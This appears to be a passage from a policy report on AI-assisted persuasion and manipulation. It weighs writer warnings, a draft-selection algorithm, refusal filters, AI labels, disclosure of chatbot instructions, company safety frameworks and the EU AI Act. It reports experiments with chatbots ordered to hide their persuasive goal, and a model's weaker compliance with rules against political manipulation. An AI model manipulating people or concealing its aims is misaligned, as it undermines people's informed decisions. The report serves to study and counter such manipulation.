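Some people mislead others by accident, because AI makes them sound surer or more extreme than they are. Röttger and colleagues tried to prevent this with a warning. In a study of 669 writers, about three-quarters had to acknowledge a pop-up before they edited the AI's paragraph, and again before they chose between it and their own paragraph. One version of the pop-up mentioned changes that most writers welcome, such as clearer writing. Another mentioned changes they dislike, such as seeming more politically extreme, and a third mentioned both.

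None of the warnings had a clear effect. Writers who saw no warning edited 23.1% of the AI's paragraphs and preferred the AI's version 57.8% of the time, and the other groups didn't differ significantly. Each group had fewer than 200 writers, so the study could have missed a change of about five percentage points, but a warning that made most people more careful would probably have had a detectable effect. Writers may not notice that their paragraph has become more extreme, or they may accept the change because the text is clearer.

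### Changing the draft

Röttger and colleagues then tried changing the AI's output. Each of 769 new writers worked with three AI paragraphs: one from an ordinary AI, one from an AI with a 113-word instruction to preserve the writer's stance, and one that a program had picked from ten drafts. The ordinary AI made writers seem 7.4 points more extreme on a 100-point scale. With the instruction, the figure was 6.2, but the difference could be due to chance. Picking from ten drafts brought the figure down to 3.4, which is 54.6% lower than with the ordinary AI.

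The program used two models that the researchers had trained on readers' ratings from the main study. One predicted where readers would place a draft between 0 (strongly against the proposition) and 100 (strongly in favour). The other used the writer's bullet points to predict where readers would have placed the writer's own paragraph. The program then calculated

*δ* = |*d* − 50| − |*o* − 50|,

where *d* is the draft's predicted score and *o* the predicted score of the writer's own paragraph. If *δ* is positive, the draft seems more extreme than the writer's own text. The program multiplied the size of *δ* by 0.688 if it was positive and by 0.448 if it was negative, and chose the draft with the lowest result. These weights are the shares of writers who objected to seeming more extreme and more moderate, respectively.

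Suppose a writer's own paragraph would score 70. A draft that scores 79 gets a penalty of 9 × 0.688 = 6.2, while one that scores 58 gets 12 × 0.448 = 5.4. The program would choose the second draft and make her seem too moderate, even though the first is closer to her view.

Writers preferred these drafts to their own paragraphs in 48.8% of cases, compared with 58.9% for the ordinary AI's drafts. AI usually makes writers seem clearer, more confident and more knowledgeable. The chosen drafts lost about 27% of the gain in apparent clarity and confidence, and 17% of the gain in apparent knowledge. These impressions are hard to separate from how extreme a writer seems, because readers who find a writer more extreme also tend to find them clearer and more confident.

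Honest users might therefore become less persuasive, but the researchers didn't test whether the chosen drafts changed fewer minds. Losing some persuasiveness seems fair if it came from AI making people sound surer than they are, but it is a real loss if it came from AI making their reasons clearer.

The program would do little to stop a manipulator, because it keeps a draft close to what the writer expressed, and someone who types a lie gets a draft close to that lie. A manipulator could also switch to a tool without the safeguard. Honest users might do the same, since they liked the ordinary drafts better. Röttger and colleagues also see little incentive for companies to build less distorting tools.

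### Accuracy rules and refusals

A rule against false claims targets manipulators more directly. In the conspiracy theory experiments, telling GPT-4o to argue truthfully made it less than half as effective at promoting the theories, but it could still mislead people with true claims.

In private life, often only the user knows the most important facts. A chatbot can check how often cataract surgery works, but not whether the tenant's boiler has failed four times. If it left out everything it couldn't check, it would be useless to her, but if it accepts her claims, it also has to accept those of a fraudster who says he owns a flat. Omissions are hard to fix for the same reason, because a tool can't add the charity's overheads to the volunteer's message if only she knows them.

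Refusals work only if the tool detects a bad aim, and fraud workers mostly ask ChatGPT to polish or translate messages that look harmless. A stricter filter would catch more of these requests but also block more honest people. Suppose 20 in every 1,000 requests for a persuasive message are manipulative. A filter that blocks 80% of those and 5% of the honest ones would stop 16 manipulative requests and 49 honest ones. The manipulators could then reword their requests.

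Companies also write rules for how their models should behave. OpenAI's are in a document called the Model Spec. An early-2025 version, which Mowshowitz summarises in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, barred models from facilitating illicit behaviour or the targeted manipulation of political views. Those rules cover a fraudster and a propagandist, but they don't obviously cover a volunteer who wants to make her neighbour feel guilty.

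Models don't always follow their developers' rules. In *SpecEval* (2025), a test of 16 models, GPT-4.1 scored 79% on average for following OpenAI's rules but did worse on avoiding political manipulation. Newer models may do better. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Model Spec* (2025) that model behaviour alone can't deal with every risk.

OpenAI has since reorganised the document around five values, including honesty and human agency. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar in practice to the old one. He quotes a passage in which the model can point out that a user might regret sending an angry email, but the user decides whether to send it.

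A writing tool could treat misleading omissions the same way. It could tell the volunteer that her neighbour will probably think £40 pays for a whole operation, and offer a sentence about the overheads. An honest volunteer who hadn't noticed the problem would benefit, while a dishonest one would only learn that her message works as intended. The warnings in Röttger and colleagues' study failed, which is a reason to doubt that this would work, but they described what AI tends to do in general, while the tool's warning would be about a specific sentence.

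### Telling the target that AI was involved

Another approach is to warn the target. Studies of AI labels seem to contradict each other, largely because they compare different things.

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) had 1,601 Americans read a GPT-4o message supporting one of four little-discussed policies. They told some readers that an expert AI had written it and others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no label. On average, the messages raised support by 9.7 points. The AI label changed that increase by 0.1 points compared with no label (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 2.0), so it is unlikely to have removed more than about a fifth of the effect. Calling the AI an expert may have made its messages more persuasive, and the messages relied on evidence, which may persuade readers whoever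 presents it.

Labels also made no meaningful difference in live conversations. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 1,500 British adults talked with a chatbot that argued for a policy. Some saw a prominent AI label before the conversation and in a banner throughout it. At least 98% of people in every group, including those who saw no label, realised they were talking to an AI, so the label added almost no information.

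Tomaino found that people argued less and changed their minds more when they thought they were talking to an AI than when they thought they were talking to a person. That is a bigger difference than the presence or absence of a label, which may explain his result. Stanford University's *AI rivals humans in political persuasion* describes similar experiments with written messages. When people thought AI had produced an argument against their own view, they were more willing to share it and more open to it, though they didn't necessarily accept it. They considered AI better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them.

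The main evidence that people are harder to persuade when they know AI is involved comes from de Wynter and Yuan (2025), in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*. They played audio versions of debates involving AI to 15 listeners in three groups. Listeners who didn't know about the AI said they had changed their position 62% of the time, compared with about 34% for those who knew that at least one debater was an AI and 35% for those who knew which debaters were. The two groups that knew were also more critical of the AI's arguments.

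Each group had only five people, so one listener who always changed their mind would add 20 points to the group's average, and one or two unusual people could explain most of the gap. The listeners were also judging a debate between others, while Tomaino's participants were defending their own opinions. Knowing about AI might make an audience look for flaws but make a participant less willing to argue.

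Findings disagree partly because researchers measure different things. Noels and colleagues describe a study in which people rated arguments as less persuasive when those arguments were labeled as AI-written. But an argument can be rated as less persuasive and still influence people just as much. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found this pattern with a chatbot that told people what they wanted to hear. Among 2,610 participants, explicit warnings about this made the chatbot seem less objective but had little effect on how much its advice influenced them.

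None of these experiments tested AI labels on messages from someone the target knew. A landlord who learns that AI wrote his tenant's letter about a broken boiler might doubt her sincerity, or might care only whether the boiler is broken. An honest tenant who admits using AI therefore risks being doubted, and a dishonest one can avoid that risk by not mentioning it.

### Telling the target what the AI wants

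*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* also tested a third group, which saw the AI label together with the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and an order to hide its goal. The table shows how far agreement moved on a 100-point scale.

| Information shown to the target | Average change |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 |

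The instructions reduced the effect by 6.8 points compared with the label alone (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 9.3). People who saw the instructions argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative, but they didn't leave sooner. This fits the Stanford experiments. People who trust an AI partly because they think it isn't trying to persuade them should become more cautious when they learn that it is.

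Targets also judged the campaign behind the chatbot more harshly and supported stronger penalties for it. An honest campaign might provoke a milder reaction, since it wouldn't order its chatbot to hide its goal. The experiment can't show how much that order mattered, because every target who saw the chatbot's goal also saw the order to hide it.

A voluntary notice could put honest persuaders at a disadvantage. If only the honest campaign displayed it, then judging by these figures, the dishonest one would move opinion twice as far. A compulsory notice would remove that disadvantage only if it were accurate. The researchers argue that disclosure should be binding and open to auditing, because a notice depends on what the campaign reports and can be misleading. Even then, targets might start to ignore notices they see every day.

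Notices that people are more familiar with may work less well. In the shopping experiment in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, 61.2% of people chose a sponsored product when the chatbot promoted such products, compared with 22.4% when they used ordinary search results. The researchers conclude that notices modelled on those in online shops appear insufficient to make this persuasion clear to shoppers. Shoppers may be so used to sponsored products that a label gives them little reason to resist.

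### Company safety frameworks

AI companies publish safety frameworks that set out which dangerous abilities they test for and what they do if a model has them. The first version of OpenAI's framework covered persuasion, with a "critical" level for models that could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed the category. OpenAI said, in a statement Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, that the framework covers a specific class of severe harms and persuasion doesn't fit the criteria. Mowshowitz found this unconvincing, although he agreed that many aspects of persuasion call for a response from society. A RAND Europe researcher told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now see persuasion as a problem for society and regulators.

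OpenAI now deals with persuasion through the Model Spec, restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The campaigning restrictions depend on the subject rather than honesty, so they limit truthful campaigners as well as liars, but not the fraudster with the flat.

Investigators could identify the fraudster because they can look beyond a single message. Fifty adverts for different flats from one account are more suspicious than one letter about a boiler. But investigators have to examine what users write, so honest users lose some privacy, and they can't see messages that someone generates with a model on their own computer.

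OpenAI may change its framework again. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company began rewriting it in August, for reasons related to hacking, not persuasion. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 version when it described the company's rules.

Google DeepMind (2025) did introduce a "critical capability level" for manipulation in September 2025. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), from April, keeps the level but calls it exploratory. A model reaches this level if its conversations could change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations enough to cause additional harm on a severe scale. "Additional" means beyond what would happen in a world without generative AI, so the level concerns uplift.

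This level wouldn't directly cover most of the people in this report's examples. One fraudulent landlord doesn't cause harm on a severe scale, although an industry of fraudsters might. The definition also concerns people who interact with the model, so it fits delegation but not a neighbour who reads a message that the volunteer wrote with AI and sent herself. In April, Google DeepMind added a lower level for significant but less severe harm in some other areas, though not for manipulation.

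If a model did reach the manipulation level, Google DeepMind would have to reduce the risk to an acceptable level before releasing it, using measures that could affect individual manipulators, such as monitoring accounts or verifying users. But the company also considers what people can already do with other models. If a rival's model is equally manipulative and has weaker safeguards, Google DeepMind may decide that releasing its own adds little risk.

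### The European Union's rules

The European Union's AI Act goes further than the company frameworks because it bans some manipulation outright. Since February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited selling or using an AI system that deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only when the system has the aim or effect of distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The system must also lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A separate ban covers AI that exploits people's vulnerability due to age, disability or their social or economic situation.

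The ban fits delegation best. If a fraudster uses an AI agent to talk flat-hunters into paying deposits, the AI system itself uses deceptive techniques, and losing a deposit could well be significant harm. If he asks a chatbot to polish an advert and then posts it, it is less clear that the AI system "deploys" anything, because he deceives the target himself. The ban fits coaching even less well, since the target never encounters anything the AI produced.

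The harm condition excludes many smaller manipulations, probably including the volunteer's misleading appeal for £40. The Act's duties for AI users also don't apply to people using AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes, so a tenant who invents a sick child to get a new boiler is probably exempt.

The Act's disclosure rule has a similar gap. Since August 2026, Article 50 has required companies that provide chatbots and similar systems to make sure people know when they are interacting with an AI. A landlord exchanging emails with the tenant's AI agent should therefore know that he is dealing with an AI. But if she copies the AI's words into her own email, this rule doesn't require her to mention the AI, because he is corresponding with her. Even where the rule applies, it requires the kind of label that made no difference to persuasion in the British experiment. A separate EU law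 requires political adverts to name their sponsors, but it doesn't govern chatbots.

Older laws cover some of what the AI Act misses. Taking a deposit for a flat one doesn't own is fraud whether or not AI wrote the advert, so the main difficulty is catching the fraudster. Making a neighbour feel guilty about a £100 dinner is usually legal, with or without AI, and a law that banned it would also ban many sincere moral appeals.
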